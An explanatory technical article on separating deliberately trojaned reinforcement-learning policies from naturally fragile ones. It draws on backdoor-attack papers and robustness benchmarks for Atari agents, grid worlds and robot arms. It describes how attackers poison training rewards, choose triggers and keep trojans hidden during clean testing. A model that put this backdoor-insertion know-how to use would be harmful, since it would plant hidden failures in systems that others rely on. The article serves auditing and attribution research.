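# Telling an inserted trojan from a policy's natural sensitivity to changes in its environment

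## Trojaned policies, triggers and fragile policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the program observes. Nowadays the policy is usually a neural network. A trojaned policy (many papers say "backdoored" instead) is one that somebody has tampered with so that it works normally until a certain cue, the trigger, appears in its observations, and then misbehaves. Policies that nobody has tampered with also misbehave, often after quite small changes in their surroundings. So when a policy fails after something odd appears in its observations, the failure alone is not enough to tell whether the policy contains a trojan or is simply fragile.

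In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in play and loses a life by missing it. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) trained policies to play Breakout and several other Atari games, and put trojans into some of the policies. The trigger is a grey square, three pixels by three, in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing that matters to the game happens. In the 2020 version, Kiourti and colleagues picked a random moment of play, drew the square on every screen from then on, and counted the game states that passed before the policy lost a life. The trojaned policies lasted 24, 27 or 32 states on average, depending on the kind of attack. About 20 states pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so these policies missed roughly the next ball or the one after.

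An observer who knows only that the policy missed the ball when the square appeared can't rule out ordinary fragility, since an ordinary policy's training never included a grey square in that corner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced more than 200 variations on familiar Atari tasks, such as new colour schemes or simplified game dynamics. These often broke the behaviour of ordinarily trained agents, though people adapt to most of them easily. In the Breakout case, fragility is an unlikely explanation because an ordinarily trained policy lasted 822 states on average with the same square on its screen. In the 2019 version, Kiourti and colleagues also tested the ordinary policy without the square. It lasted 723 states with the square and 613 without it, with a large spread in both cases, so the square did it no visible harm.

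### Policies, returns and environments

At each step of a reinforcement learning task, the environment (a game, a simulated room, a road) is in some state and gives the policy an observation. The policy assigns probabilities to the available actions and samples one. The environment then returns a reward and moves to its next state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid world in which an agent (the policy together with the body or game piece it controls) has to reach a green square without stepping into orange squares that stand for lava. Reaching the green square at step t, out of a maximum of T, earns 1 − 0.9·t/T, and every other event earns 0. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that arrives at step 25 earns 0.91, and one that walks into the lava earns nothing.

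The return of a policy π in an environment E is the total reward that it can expect to collect over an episode:

J(π, E) = 𝔼[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and 𝔼 is the average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. Researchers estimate this average by running many episodes.

Training also involves chance. A training seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it fixes the network's initial weights and the random draws that follow. The same procedure run with a different seed yields a different policy, sometimes a much worse one. In Ashcraft and colleagues' memory task, where the agent must recall an object it saw earlier, only 90 of 180 untampered training runs reached a 95% success rate. An ordinary policy for a task is therefore one of many that the procedure could have produced,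 and it may be unusually sturdy or unusually weak.

A standard policy, π, comes from ordinary training without tampering and serves as the baseline. The trojaned policy is π_T. The clean environment, E, is the task without the trigger, and the triggered environment, E′, is the same task with it. A standard policy is not trained to react to the trigger, so any change in its behaviour between E and E′ is its natural sensitivity. Kiourti and colleagues formally addressed this sensitivity by requiring the standard policy to perform similarly in both environments.

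"The same task" has to include the same reward. Many papers use the term "poisoned environment", and in some of them it covers a changed reward as well as the trigger. In one task from *Backdoors in DRL*, a simulated car is supposed to drive to a green circle and avoid a red one, and the poisoned version reverses the reward. Untampered policies score 31 to 33 in the clean version and between −7.6 and −9.1 in the poisoned one. These negative scores are not evidence of fragility, because a policy that ignored the trigger and kept driving to the green circle would also lose reward under the reversed rules. Only 3 or 4% of these policies' episodes in the poisoned version counted as successes, meaning arrivals at the red circle. Comparing J(π, E) with J(π, E′) requires scoring both with the original reward.

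### How a trigger comes to control behaviour

Attackers insert most of these trojans during training, by adding the trigger to a small share of the observations and changing the accompanying rewards to favour the unwanted behaviour whenever the trigger is present. The training algorithm cannot distinguish false rewards from real ones, so it reinforces the link between trigger and behaviour. The rest of the training data still rewards the proper task, so the policy learns that too. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, describe the result as multitask learning, with the trigger indicating which of two tasks to perform. Kiourti and colleagues needed to tamper with only 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) for their targeted attacks. Attackers can also tamper with a policy after training. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) lists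 an attack that directly edits a trained policy's parameters.

### Targeted and untargeted trojans

A targeted trojan makes a policy produce one chosen action or outcome, called the target behaviour. In the Atari experiments the target was a single action, and Kiourti and colleagues found that their targeted policies chose it 99 to 100% of the time when the trigger was on screen. Elsewhere the target is an outcome that takes many actions to reach, such as driving to the red circle or picking the wrong one of two objects.

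An untargeted trojan makes a policy behave poorly when triggered, without aiming for a particular action. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes two forms in the literature, one in which the triggered policy takes random, unsuitable actions and one in which it fails as quickly as possible. Kiourti and colleagues give random steering in a self-driving car as an example. In Breakout, the untargeted attack was only slightly less effective than the targeted ones. The untargeted policy lasted 32 states, compared with 24 and 27 for the targeted policies.

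The two leave quite different evidence. General confusion would not usually make a policy press one button in 99% of triggered states when standard policies spread their choices over several, although a fragile policy can occasionally get stuck repeating itself. If the target is known, an investigator can therefore check whether a policy moved towards it, as well as whether the policy did badly. The answers can differ. In *When the World Lies* (2026), a trigger patch cut clean controllers' success on one task from 81% to 52% without moving their actions towards the target.

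Kiourti and colleagues plotted the actions of a policy with an untargeted trojan in the game Crazy Climber and found that no single action dominated under the trigger. They add that the triggered pattern is hard to tell from the normal one without already knowing the normal one. The remaining evidence is a loss of performance, which natural sensitivity also produces. Identifying an untargeted trojan therefore depends almost entirely on knowing how a standard policy behaves under the same trigger.

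### Triggers the environment can and cannot produce

The grey square in Breakout never occurs in the real game, so somebody has to insert it between the game and the policy. Ashcraft and Karra call this a simple trigger, and later papers call it an out-of-distribution trigger. Ashcraft and Karra define a simple trigger as a pattern in observations outside Ω, the set of all observations that the environment can produce, and an in-distribution trigger as a pattern in observations inside Ω. For one simple trigger, they greyed out the top left corner of the screen in Atari Boxing. Their trojaned policy averaged a reward of 52 in clean play and −60 with the corner grey.

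For the in-distribution trigger, they built a grid world with a "river" of lava that has one gap for crossing, and an extra line of three lava squares whose position varies. In most layouts, the extra line is only an obstacle. When it meets the river to form a cross or a T, and the agent has this shape in view, the trojan should make the agent walk into one of the squares of the pattern. The trigger consists of ordinary lava, and the unmodified environment can produce the same layout. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger, and entered the trigger pattern in 94 of 100 episodes in which it observed the trigger.

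Those figures show that the agent behaves very differently in the two sets of episodes, but not how much of the difference comes from the tampering, because Ashcraft and Karra report no run of an untampered agent on the cross layouts. An ordinary agent seems unlikely to walk into that particular shape 94 times in 100. Still, a layout with lava in an awkward place might well be harder for any agent.

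The follow-up work does have such a comparison. Ashcraft and colleagues scattered ten lava squares at random over a grid and used a cross of five as the trigger. Trojaned agents scored 93% on the triggered task, and untampered agents scored 23 to 25%. An agent can reach the goal without seeing the cross, and the scoring treats normal behaviour as correct in such episodes. Some of the 23 to 25% probably consists of agents that reached the goal safely and never saw the trigger, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary agents mistakenly enter the cross.

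An in-distribution trigger is easier to set off in the field because the attacker doesn't need access to the policy's inputs. But the attacker also risks the pattern appearing by chance while the buyer is testing. In the memory task, where the trigger is a sequence of colours on nine wall squares, there are 6⁹ = 10,077,696 possible sequences, so an exact match is very unlikely. Even so, Ashcraft and colleagues often saw trojaned agents misbehave without the trigger, especially when the wall colours resembled it. They reduced the problem by also training the agents to behave normally on near matches.

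The interpretation of a failure depends partly on whether the trigger lies inside Ω. A standard policy has had no training outside Ω, so there is no particular reason to expect it to cope with a grey square or a scrambled reading, and natural sensitivity remains a plausible explanation until somebody checks. A failure inside Ω is more suspicious because a competent standard policy should cope there. However, it may still fail on a layout that occurs once in ten million episodes, since training will hardly ever have covered it.

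Some work, such as *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), requires that triggered states have no overlap with the environment's normal states. The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers is not always sharp, however. In the driving task, the trigger is two normally wandering blocks holding fixed positions beside the car. The blocks could be in those positions by chance at any single moment, but almost certainly not for a whole episode. Ashcraft and colleagues count the trigger as in-distribution because their policies receive one observation at a time. They leave open the harder case of a policy with memory.

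Triggers can also extend over time. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) separates instant triggers, such as a patch on a single image, from sequential ones, such as a run of actions over four steps. In two-player games the sequence can come from the opponent, as in *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), so an attacker can set off the trojan without tampering with the victim's observations. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used triggers outside the simulator, attacking a physical TurtleBot3 robot with small printed patches.

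### The researcher and the auditor

Two people need to tell a trojan from fragility, and they start with very different information. One is the researcher who claims to have inserted the trojan, who knows the trigger and the intended behaviour. She usually controls the training process too, so she can train standard policies alongside the trojaned one and show all of them the same trigger. She risks overclaiming, because a collapse in return under the trigger looks like a successful attack even if the trigger would have disrupted any policy and so shows only fragility.

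The other is the auditor, who receives a finished policy from somebody else and has to decide whether to trust it. He does not know the trigger, or whether there is one, and he may have no clean policy to compare it with. The US intelligence agency IARPA ran a research programme on this problem. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), assumes that a third party develops the model and the buyer must validate it. Reese and colleagues say that when a network consistently gets one category of input wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a trojan or bad training.

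False alarms were a major issue throughout that programme, even though its evaluation team had built the test models and knew which ones contained trojans. The team tried to keep the models as accurate and robust as it reasonably could, to reduce the number of ordinary errors that could be mistaken for trojans. Reese and colleagues report that the confusion persisted, and that the teams building detectors had to design filters for false positives, many of which were ordinary misclassifications.

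## The conditions that separate a trojan from a fragile policy

To distinguish trojaned policies from fragile ones, Kiourti and colleagues define a successful trojan by comparing a trojaned policy with a standard one in environments with and without the trigger. The trojaned policy must earn about as much as the standard policy when the trigger is absent, and much less when it is present. The baseline condition requires the standard policy to earn about the same in both environments.

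### The conditions on return

Without the trigger, the returns of the two policies must differ by less than a tolerance ε1:

|J(π, E) − J(π_T, E)| < ε1

This clean-return condition keeps the trojan hidden, because a buyer who tests the policy in the ordinary environment sees a normal score.

The attacker wants the trojaned policy to earn as little reward as possible when the trigger is present. Kiourti and colleagues express this as a gap to maximise but set no minimum, so readers have to judge whether a given gap is large enough.

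The baseline condition has a tolerance of its own, ε2:

|J(π, E) − J(π, E′)| < ε2

Kiourti and colleagues explain the condition's purpose in the same words in 2019 and 2020: "To differentiate the Trojan from inherent sensitivities that may already exist" in the standard model. They give no number for either tolerance, and choosing ε2 is itself a statistical problem. Because the condition uses an absolute value, it also rules out triggers that raise the standard policy's score. This makes sense because a standard policy that improves is still reacting to the trigger, and its higher score would make a trojaned policy look worse by comparison.

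### Two versions of the gap

The 2019 and 2020 versions of the paper measure the gap from different starting points:

2019: J(π, E) − J(π_T, E′)

2020: J(π, E′) − J(π_T, E′)

In the 2019 text, the standard policy plays without the trigger and the trojaned policy plays with it. Both the policy and the environment differ, so the gap between their results combines the effect of the tampering with the effect the trigger would have on any policy. In the 2020 text, both policies play with the trigger, so only the policy differs.

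Suppose a standard policy earns 100 without the trigger and 40 with it, and a suspect policy earns 98 and 35. (These numbers are invented.) The 2019 gap is 100 − 35 = 65, which looks like a devastating attack. The 2020 gap is 40 − 35 = 5. The trigger costs the standard policy 60 points, and those 60 points are the whole difference between the two gaps:

2019 gap = 2020 gap + [J(π, E) − J(π, E′)]

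The bracketed term is the standard policy's natural sensitivity, measured in terms of return. If the baseline condition holds, this term is smaller than ε2 and the two gaps are nearly equal. The 2019 definition therefore works if all of its conditions are checked. Quoting the 2019 gap alone can present ordinary fragility as a trojan, as in the example, where the baseline condition fails by a wide margin.

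Kiourti and colleagues don't explain the change. It doesn't affect an attacker who has already picked a trigger and is training the policy, because the trojaned policy appears only in the second term, which is the same in both versions. But it matters a lot when choosing the trigger. Blanking out the whole screen would produce a huge gap in the 2019 version with almost any policy, tampered with or not, and a gap near zero in the 2020 version.

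### The difference in differences

Even the 2020 gap can mislead on its own. A badly trained policy that earns 20 with or without the trigger, next to a standard policy that earns 100 in both cases, has a gap of 80 and no trojan. The clean-return condition excludes this case. A single quantity can deal with both problems by asking how much more the trigger costs the suspect policy than it costs the standard one:

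D = [J(π_T, E) − J(π_T, E′)] − [J(π, E) − J(π, E′)]

Economists call this kind of comparison a difference in differences. The same four returns can be regrouped by environment:

D = [J(π, E′) − J(π_T, E′)] − [J(π, E) − J(π_T, E)]

The first bracket is now the 2020 gap. The second is the difference in clean returns, which the clean-return condition keeps between −ε1 and ε1. So D is within ε1 of the 2020 gap. Starting from the 2019 gap gives a weaker guarantee, that D is at least the 2019 gap minus ε1 minus ε2, because natural sensitivity must also be subtracted.

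Four invented cases show how the measures behave:

| Case | Standard policy, without → with trigger | Suspect policy, without → with trigger | 2019 gap | 2020 gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that hurts everyone | 100 → 40 | 98 → 35 | 65 | 5 | 3 |
| Badly trained suspect | 100 → 100 | 20 → 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Trojan with a harmless-looking trigger | 100 → 97 | 98 → 35 | 65 | 62 | 60 |
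| Trojan with a harmful trigger | 100 → 40 | 98 → 5 | 95 | 35 | 33 |

The last row shows one reason to keep the baseline condition even though D already subtracts natural sensitivity. The subtraction assumes that, without tampering, the suspect policy would have lost the same 60 points under the trigger as the standard policy did. But training runs differ by chance, and an untampered policy from an unlucky run might have lost 90, so the extra 33 points could be bad luck. When the standard policy loses only 3 points, as in the row above, there is less reason to expect an untampered policy to lose 60 more.

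The other reason is that returns often have a floor. If no policy can earn less than 0 and the trigger takes the standard policy down to 5, a trojaned policy can't do much worse, so D would be near zero even if the trojan worked perfectly. A small D is therefore informative only when the standard policy still performs reasonably well under the trigger.

### The Breakout results

The 2019 experiments on Breakout cover all four cells of the comparison, but they measure time to failure (the number of states before the policy loses a life) instead of return. Kiourti and colleagues tested a standard policy and three trojaned ones, each with and without the grey square. In the strong targeted attack, the attacker can change the policy's observations, rewards and actions during training, while in the weak version the attacker can't change the actions.

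| Policy | States survived without trigger | States survived with trigger | Fall | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 613 | 723 | −110 | |
| Strong targeted trojan | 660 | 24 | 636 | 746 |
| Weak targeted trojan | 621 | 26 | 595 | 705 |
| Untargeted trojan | 741 | 20 | 721 | 831 |

For the strong targeted trojan, D is (660 − 24) − (613 − 723) = 636 + 110 = 746 states. The 2020 formula gives a gap of 723 − 24 = 699. The remaining 47 states come from the clean runs, in which the trojaned policy happened to outlast the standard one.

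D is larger than the trojaned policy's own fall because the standard policy lasted longer with the square than without it. That increase is weak evidence of a real effect. The standard deviations for the standard policy are 364 and 371 states, so if each average came from thirty runs, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 95. The square probably has no effect on the standard policy, in which case the trojaned policy's fall of 636 states is the better estimate of the trojan's effect. Either figure is nearly all of the trojaned policy's normal survival time, and nothing in the standard policy's results suggests that the square could cause such a fall in an untampered policy.

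The table has only one standard policy, though, so the result depends on that policy being typical. And if ε2 were, say, 50 states, these averages would fail the baseline condition even though the change is in the harmless direction.

The 2020 version extends the time-to-failure test to five games but reports figures only with the trigger present. These figures give the 2020 gap, but D has to be inferred from the claim that the trojaned policies play normally without the trigger. The table below compares standard policies with strong targeted trojans and also lists the points each gained before losing a life.

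| Game | States survived, standard | States survived, trojaned | Gap | Points gained, standard | Points gained, trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 822 | 24 | 798 | 250 | 1 |
| Q*bert | 570 | 34 | 536 | 7,890 | 70 |
| Seaquest | 274 | 33 | 241 | 220 | 10 |
| Space Invaders | 221 | 75 | 146 | 161 | 2 |
| Crazy Climber | 664 | 423 | 241 | 13,870 | 0 |

Survival time is much weaker evidence in some games than in Breakout. In Crazy Climber, both policies' survival times have standard deviations of about 480 states, twice the difference between their means. The scores clearly distinguish the policies there, because the trojaned policy survived for 423 states on average without scoring once. In Space Invaders, the policy with the weak targeted trojan lasted 140 states and the standard policy 221, again with a wide spread. The trojaned policy gained 13 points, compared with 161 for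 the standard policy.

The action counts provide separate evidence for the targeted trojans. In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues proposed comparing how often the trojaned policy takes the target action, which was 99 to 100% of the time, with how often a standard policy takes it. Breakout has four actions, so a policy that used them evenly would choose the target 25% of the time. The 2020 version of the measure uses only the trojaned policy's percentage.

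The 2020 version also gives less direct evidence for the baseline condition than the 2019 version. The 2019 performance plots for six games include a standard model, which, according to the text, the trigger does not influence, as expected. In the 2020 version, the same claim carries the note "not shown in figure". The standard policies' long survival times under the trigger support the claim, but the matching times without the trigger are missing, so a reader can't tell whether the 221 states in Space Invaders are normal or already reduced.

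### Why an attacker needs the baseline condition

Kiourti and colleagues list the baseline condition among the attacker's objectives, although it involves only the standard policy and the two environments, not the trojaned policy. The attacker can't alter the standard policy, which is whatever ordinary training would have produced, but does choose the trigger, which is the only difference between E and E′. In practice, the condition therefore restricts the choice of trigger, and an attacker can test a candidate on clean policies before poisoning anything.

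An attacker doesn't need to tamper with a policy to exploit a trigger that breaks every policy. If covering the ball in Breakout makes all policies miss it, poisoning the training data adds work and a risk of discovery for no extra effect.

A trigger that works on every policy also gives an attacker no selective control. Someone who wants one company's robots to fail on command gains little from a pattern that stops everybody's robots, including his own. This is especially clear in the two-player games of Wang and colleagues, where the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent, because moves that beat every policy would simply be good play.

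People are also more likely to notice a pattern if it makes clean models fail, since someone testing a clean model may come across the failure and train it away. This applies mainly to in-distribution triggers, which clean policies can meet in normal use. It applies less to out-of-distribution triggers. For example, hardly anyone will test a clean Breakout policy with a grey square in the corner.

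The square's design fits these constraints. It sits away from the play, and Kiourti and colleagues chose a shade that stands out from the background. The shade matters because the policy has to detect the trigger to learn from it. They found that smaller patterns required more poisoning during training.

*When the World Lies* reports a similar lower limit. Its attack tampers with a world model, a learned simulator that the victim then uses to train or run a controller. In one experiment, the trigger was faint noise added to the camera image. With noise of up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, the tampered model's clean success rate was 81%, the same as the untampered model's. With noise of up to 8 levels, the trigger still controlled 95% of the steps on which it appeared, but clean success fell to 45% on average and varied greatly between training runs, because the model could no longer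 separate triggered images from clean ones. A trigger that is too faint can violate the clean-return condition, while one that is too disruptive violates the baseline condition.

Unlike an attacker, people who build test sets can also change the standard policy. Reese and colleagues say that the robustness of the IARPA test models widens the difference between trojans and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed after training to make an untampered network fail.

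### An attacker who only wants harm

One could object that a saboteur has no reason to care about these conditions. If he wants a delivery robot to crash when it sees a certain sticker, a sticker that crashes every robot will do, and the harm to the owner is the same. He may even prefer such a sticker, since it still works if the owner retrains the policy.

The objection is right about what attackers want, since they can do damage without meeting the baseline condition. Kiourti and colleagues obscure this by listing the condition among the attacker's aims, but their stated reason for it is to tell the trojan apart from existing sensitivities, which is a matter of attribution. If the sticker crashes clean robots just as reliably, the saboteur has found a weakness in ordinary training, and any tampering he did was not the cause of the crash.

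Replacing a trojaned policy with one from a trusted source should remove the problem. If the policy is only fragile, another one produced by the same ordinary procedure probably won't help, and accusing the supplier of sabotage would be unjust. The owner can't tell the two cases apart from the symptoms alone. Reese and colleagues note that a patch that causes strong misclassification of an image could be a trojan's trigger or an adversarial example, and that researchers have deliberately used adversarial perturbations as triggers.

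However, the attribution argument doesn't justify the strictest form of the baseline condition. In the invented case where the trigger takes the standard policy from 100 to 40 and the trojaned one from 98 to 5, the condition fails even though the tampering may well have caused part of the damage. If the trojan is targeted, the direction of the policy's actions can still reveal the tampering. *When the World Lies* applied the same trigger to clean and poisoned models to separate a targeted hijack from the ordinary degradation that an unfamiliar image can cause. Across its four planning tasks, the average cosine between the controller's action and the attacker's target (1 for the same direction, 0 for no relation) was about 0 for clean models and 0.69 to 0.95 for poisoned ones.

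So the baseline condition is best read as a requirement for attributing the whole loss of return to the tampering. When it isn't met, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a movement towards the target that clean policies don't make, but an untargeted trojan may not leave any.

### What later definitions keep

A quick way to test a definition of a trojaned policy is to substitute an untampered policy and check whether it qualifies. It doesn't qualify under Kiourti and colleagues' conditions. The clean returns match exactly, the 2020 gap is zero, and the baseline condition keeps the 2019 gap below ε2. Most later definitions fail this test because both of their conditions, one for behaviour without the trigger and one for behaviour with it, are on the trojaned policy.

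In early work, Wang and colleagues wanted their trojaned agents to fail with high probability under the trigger and behave normally against normal opponents. In *BAFFLE* (2022), an attack that hides trojans in published datasets, the objective is likewise for the poisoned agent to maximise its return in normal scenarios and minimise it when the trigger appears. *UNIDOOR* (2025) defines stealth as the trojaned policy making decisions indistinguishable from a clean policy's when the trigger is absent.

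Among the 2026 papers, *BehaviorGuard* defines a trojaned policy by the probabilities it assigns to its actions. These should be close to a clean policy's on ordinary inputs and close to a target policy's on triggered inputs. This is stricter than comparing returns, since two policies can earn the same return while acting differently. But a clean policy can also meet this definition, because it matches itself on ordinary inputs and meets the other requirement if the trigger naturally pushes it into the target behaviour.

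The missing comparison also matters for interpreting the results. With no defence in place, the average Breakout score in *BehaviorGuard* falls from 445 in the clean environment to 33 in the poisoned one. The trojan is the likely cause, given what Kiourti and colleagues found with the same kind of attack, but establishing this for these runs would require a clean policy's score under the trigger.

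*PolicyGuard* uses a definition from *PolicyCleanse* (2022) in which the agent switches from a winning policy to a failing one when triggered. As a description of behaviour, this also fits a fragile policy that wins except when some pattern appears. The definition refers to a trigger and a policy designed to fail, which implies that somebody built the switch, but an auditor who sees only behaviour can't observe the design. In one set of experiments, *PolicyGuard* hard-codes the switch, so that a separate adversarial policy takes over whenever the trigger appears. The researcher can then attribute the change in behaviour to the tampering by construction, although testing the original policy under the same trigger would still show whether it fails without the switch.

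*Beware Untrusted Simulators* has the most explicit mathematics, which helps explain why the baseline condition is left out. Its attack-success objective minimises the error between the poisoned policy's action under the trigger and the target action. Its stealth objective minimises the difference in expected return between the poisoned policy and an unpoisoned one on the clean task. Both are minimised over the poisoned policy, which the baseline condition doesn't contain, so adding that condition would not change the solution. Leaving it out is reasonable when training a trojan, but it leaves open whether the training caused the finished attack's effect.

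*Beware Untrusted Simulators* requires triggered states to lie outside the normal set of states, but this still does not separate a trojan from a fragile policy, because a standard policy has not been trained on such states. In the simulated robot tasks, for instance, the trigger is an artificial flag appended to the observation. If that flag is zero throughout ordinary training, the network weights attached to it may keep their random initial values, and switching it on would then feed an arbitrary signal into the policy.

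The paper's results include the clean return of unpoisoned policies but not their attack success rate. In Breakout and Pacman, the target action is to do nothing, which an unpoisoned policy presumably does some of the time. The paper's attack, Daze, has success rates of 97.6% and 99.4% in these games, which are unlikely to be due to chance, but an unpoisoned policy that did nothing whenever the trigger appeared would also score highly.

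For the simulated robots, the failed attacks serve as an unplanned control. SleeperNets-C, a rival method, used the same flag as Daze but produced the target action in only 0 to 7.5% of cases in the three standard robot tasks, while Daze produced it in 92 to 98.5%. The flag alone evidently doesn't force the target action. A standard policy would be a better control, because the SleeperNets-C policies were trained with the flag and might have learned to ignore it.

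*When the World Lies* also defines a backdoor by two conditions, normal output on clean inputs and the target output on triggered ones. This formal definition omits the baseline condition, but the paper's experiments supply the evidence for it through matched trigger controls, which apply the identical patch to controllers built on clean world models. On a simulated walking task, the clean controller scored 940 with and without the patch, while the poisoned one fell from 961 to 42. On a running task, the clean controller fell from 887 to 875 and the poisoned one from 861 to 1. Natural sensitivity therefore accounts for at most 12 points, and the poisoned controllers lost 919 and 848 points more than the clean ones.

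In one task from the same experiments, the clean-return condition is the one least well met. The task uses a four-legged body. Controllers built on a clean world model averaged a return of 697 without the trigger, while the poisoned ones averaged 519 without it and 209 with it. The 2019 formula would give a gap of 488 points, but 178 of those are lost even without the trigger. The poisoned controllers' return falls by 310 points when the trigger is present, and any loss that the patch causes in a clean controller would have to be subtracted from that.

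## How strongly normally trained policies react to changed surroundings

The baseline condition rules out any trigger that noticeably changes a standard policy's return, so few triggers can meet it if standard policies are very fragile. How fragile they look depends on where the change comes from. A policy may cope with most everyday changes and still fail under a perturbation optimised to harm it, or against an opponent trained to beat it.

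### Everyday changes

Many recent measurements come from simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but the baseline condition applies to them too. If a completed task counts as a reward of 1 and a failed one as 0, the average return is the success rate.

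Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on variations of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, changing one aspect at a time. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene, or turned it by 2° to 10°. In other tests, they changed the arm's starting joint angles or the lighting's colour, direction, highlights and shadows. The models completed between 76.5% and 97.6% of the unchanged tasks, and the table shows how many percentage points they lost.

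| Change | Average fall | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 (π0-fast) | 91 (UniVLA) |
| Robot starting position | 60 | 45 (UniVLA) | 88 (π0) |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 10 (π0-fast) | 70 (Nora) |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 (π0-fast) | 61 (UniVLA) |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 (OpenVLA-OFT_m) | 72 (OpenVLA) |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 (OpenVLA-OFT_m) | 50 (OpenVLA) |
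| Background textures | 23 | 3 (OpenVLA-OFT_w) | 65 (WorldVLA) |

Half of the ten models are OpenVLA or descendants of it, so the averages are weighted towards that family and the ranges are more useful. Every model lost at least 45 points when the arm started in a different position, while the loss from new lighting ranged from 6 to 72 points.

A year later, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released models on the *LIBERO-Plus* tasks. All six succeeded between 96.52% and 98.10% of the time on the unchanged tasks. Lighting changes lowered their average success by only about 2 points, to 95.42%, but camera changes still lowered it by about 39 points, to 58.26%, and robot changes lowered it to 60.35%.

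Before publishing the benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their models could solve, which could make policies look more fragile than they are. The effect seems small, at least for OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate under camera changes fell from 59.7% in the original tests to 56.4% on the final benchmark. Under lighting changes, its success rate rose from 85.8% to 88.7%.

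Wang, Rao and colleagues count only three of their six evaluations as faithful to the official procedure. Success rates under camera changes in those three were 44.65%, 64.40% and 70.63%, so the large losses don't depend on the less certain results. They ran one trained copy of each model three times, which measures how much scores vary between runs but not between retrained copies. Both studies of these benchmarks used only simulation.

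### Why a moved camera does more harm than a new lamp

Wang, Rao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that moving the camera changes the relation between where an object appears in the image and where the arm has to go, whereas new lighting changes the colours but not this relation. Experiments by Fei and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene reduced the performance of five of their models only a little, but moving the target object reduced it much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models may have learned where the targets usually are instead of how to recognise them.

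Small errors can also grow. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, added noise to the movements of the VLA π0. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum cut its success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely. They attribute this to training on a fixed set of demonstrations, which gives the policy no practice at correcting its own mistakes. One bad movement takes the arm to a position the demonstrations didn't cover, the next movement is worse, and the accumulated error can grow with the square of the number of steps. A policy that trains by acting learns to correct some of its mistakes, so its error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

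A strange patch in the image could slightly disturb the first few movements and start the same process as noise in the movements, although such noise isn't a trigger. A large drop in success therefore doesn't imply that the patch had a large direct effect on the policy.

Much of the tolerance to lighting seems to come from a second, wrist-mounted camera, whose close-up view changes less. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, lost 11.3 points under new lighting, while a version trained without it lost 27.1. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43 to 67% of the time, but success fell to nearly zero when every camera was blacked out.

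A policy can also tolerate a change because it ignores that part of its input. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the usual one. A standard policy of this type would easily meet the baseline condition for a trigger made of words on those tasks. If a suspect policy of the same type had its performance collapse on those tasks when one phrase appeared, ordinary sensitivity to wording would be a poor explanation.

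### The same fall in three settings

FastWAM, one of the six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, succeeded 96.55% of the time on the unchanged tasks, 44.65% under camera changes and 94.22% under lighting changes. Suppose an auditor has a suspect policy of the same type, whose success rate drops from 96% to 45% when something in the scene changes. The table compares this hypothetical drop with the measured ones, using D, the suspect policy's drop minus the standard policy's. The last row makes the same comparison for OpenVLA.

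| Model and change | Standard policy, before → after (%) | Suspect policy, before → after (%) | D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, camera | 96.6 → 44.7 | 96 → 45 | −1 |
| FastWAM, lighting | 96.6 → 94.2 | 96 → 45 | 49 |
| OpenVLA, lighting | 76.5 → 4.4 | 76 → 25 | −21 |

A suspect FastWAM policy might lose 51 points when either the camera or the lighting changes. If the camera moved, the drop is not evidence of tampering, because a standard FastWAM policy loses just as much. If only the lighting changed, the drop needs an explanation other than normal sensitivity, and a trojan is one possibility. A standard OpenVLA policy loses more than 51 points under new lighting, so a suspect OpenVLA policy with the same drop would be more robust than the standard one.

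FastWAM's 94.22% success rate under changed lighting is an average over many conditions, whereas a trigger is usually one particular condition. The benchmark contains 1,142 lighting tasks, so FastWAM failed about 66 of them per run, compared with about 39 if it had failed at its normal rate. Some lamp colours or angles may well make it fail regularly. An auditor can use the average to decide which changes are worth investigating, but would then need to test the standard policy under the exact lighting that made the suspect policy fail.

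Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per pair, and it consistently succeeded less often than it would have if the two effects were independent. A normally trained policy might therefore still succeed when a trigger appears in the usual scene, but fail when the camera is also slightly out of place.

### Tolerance differs between similar models

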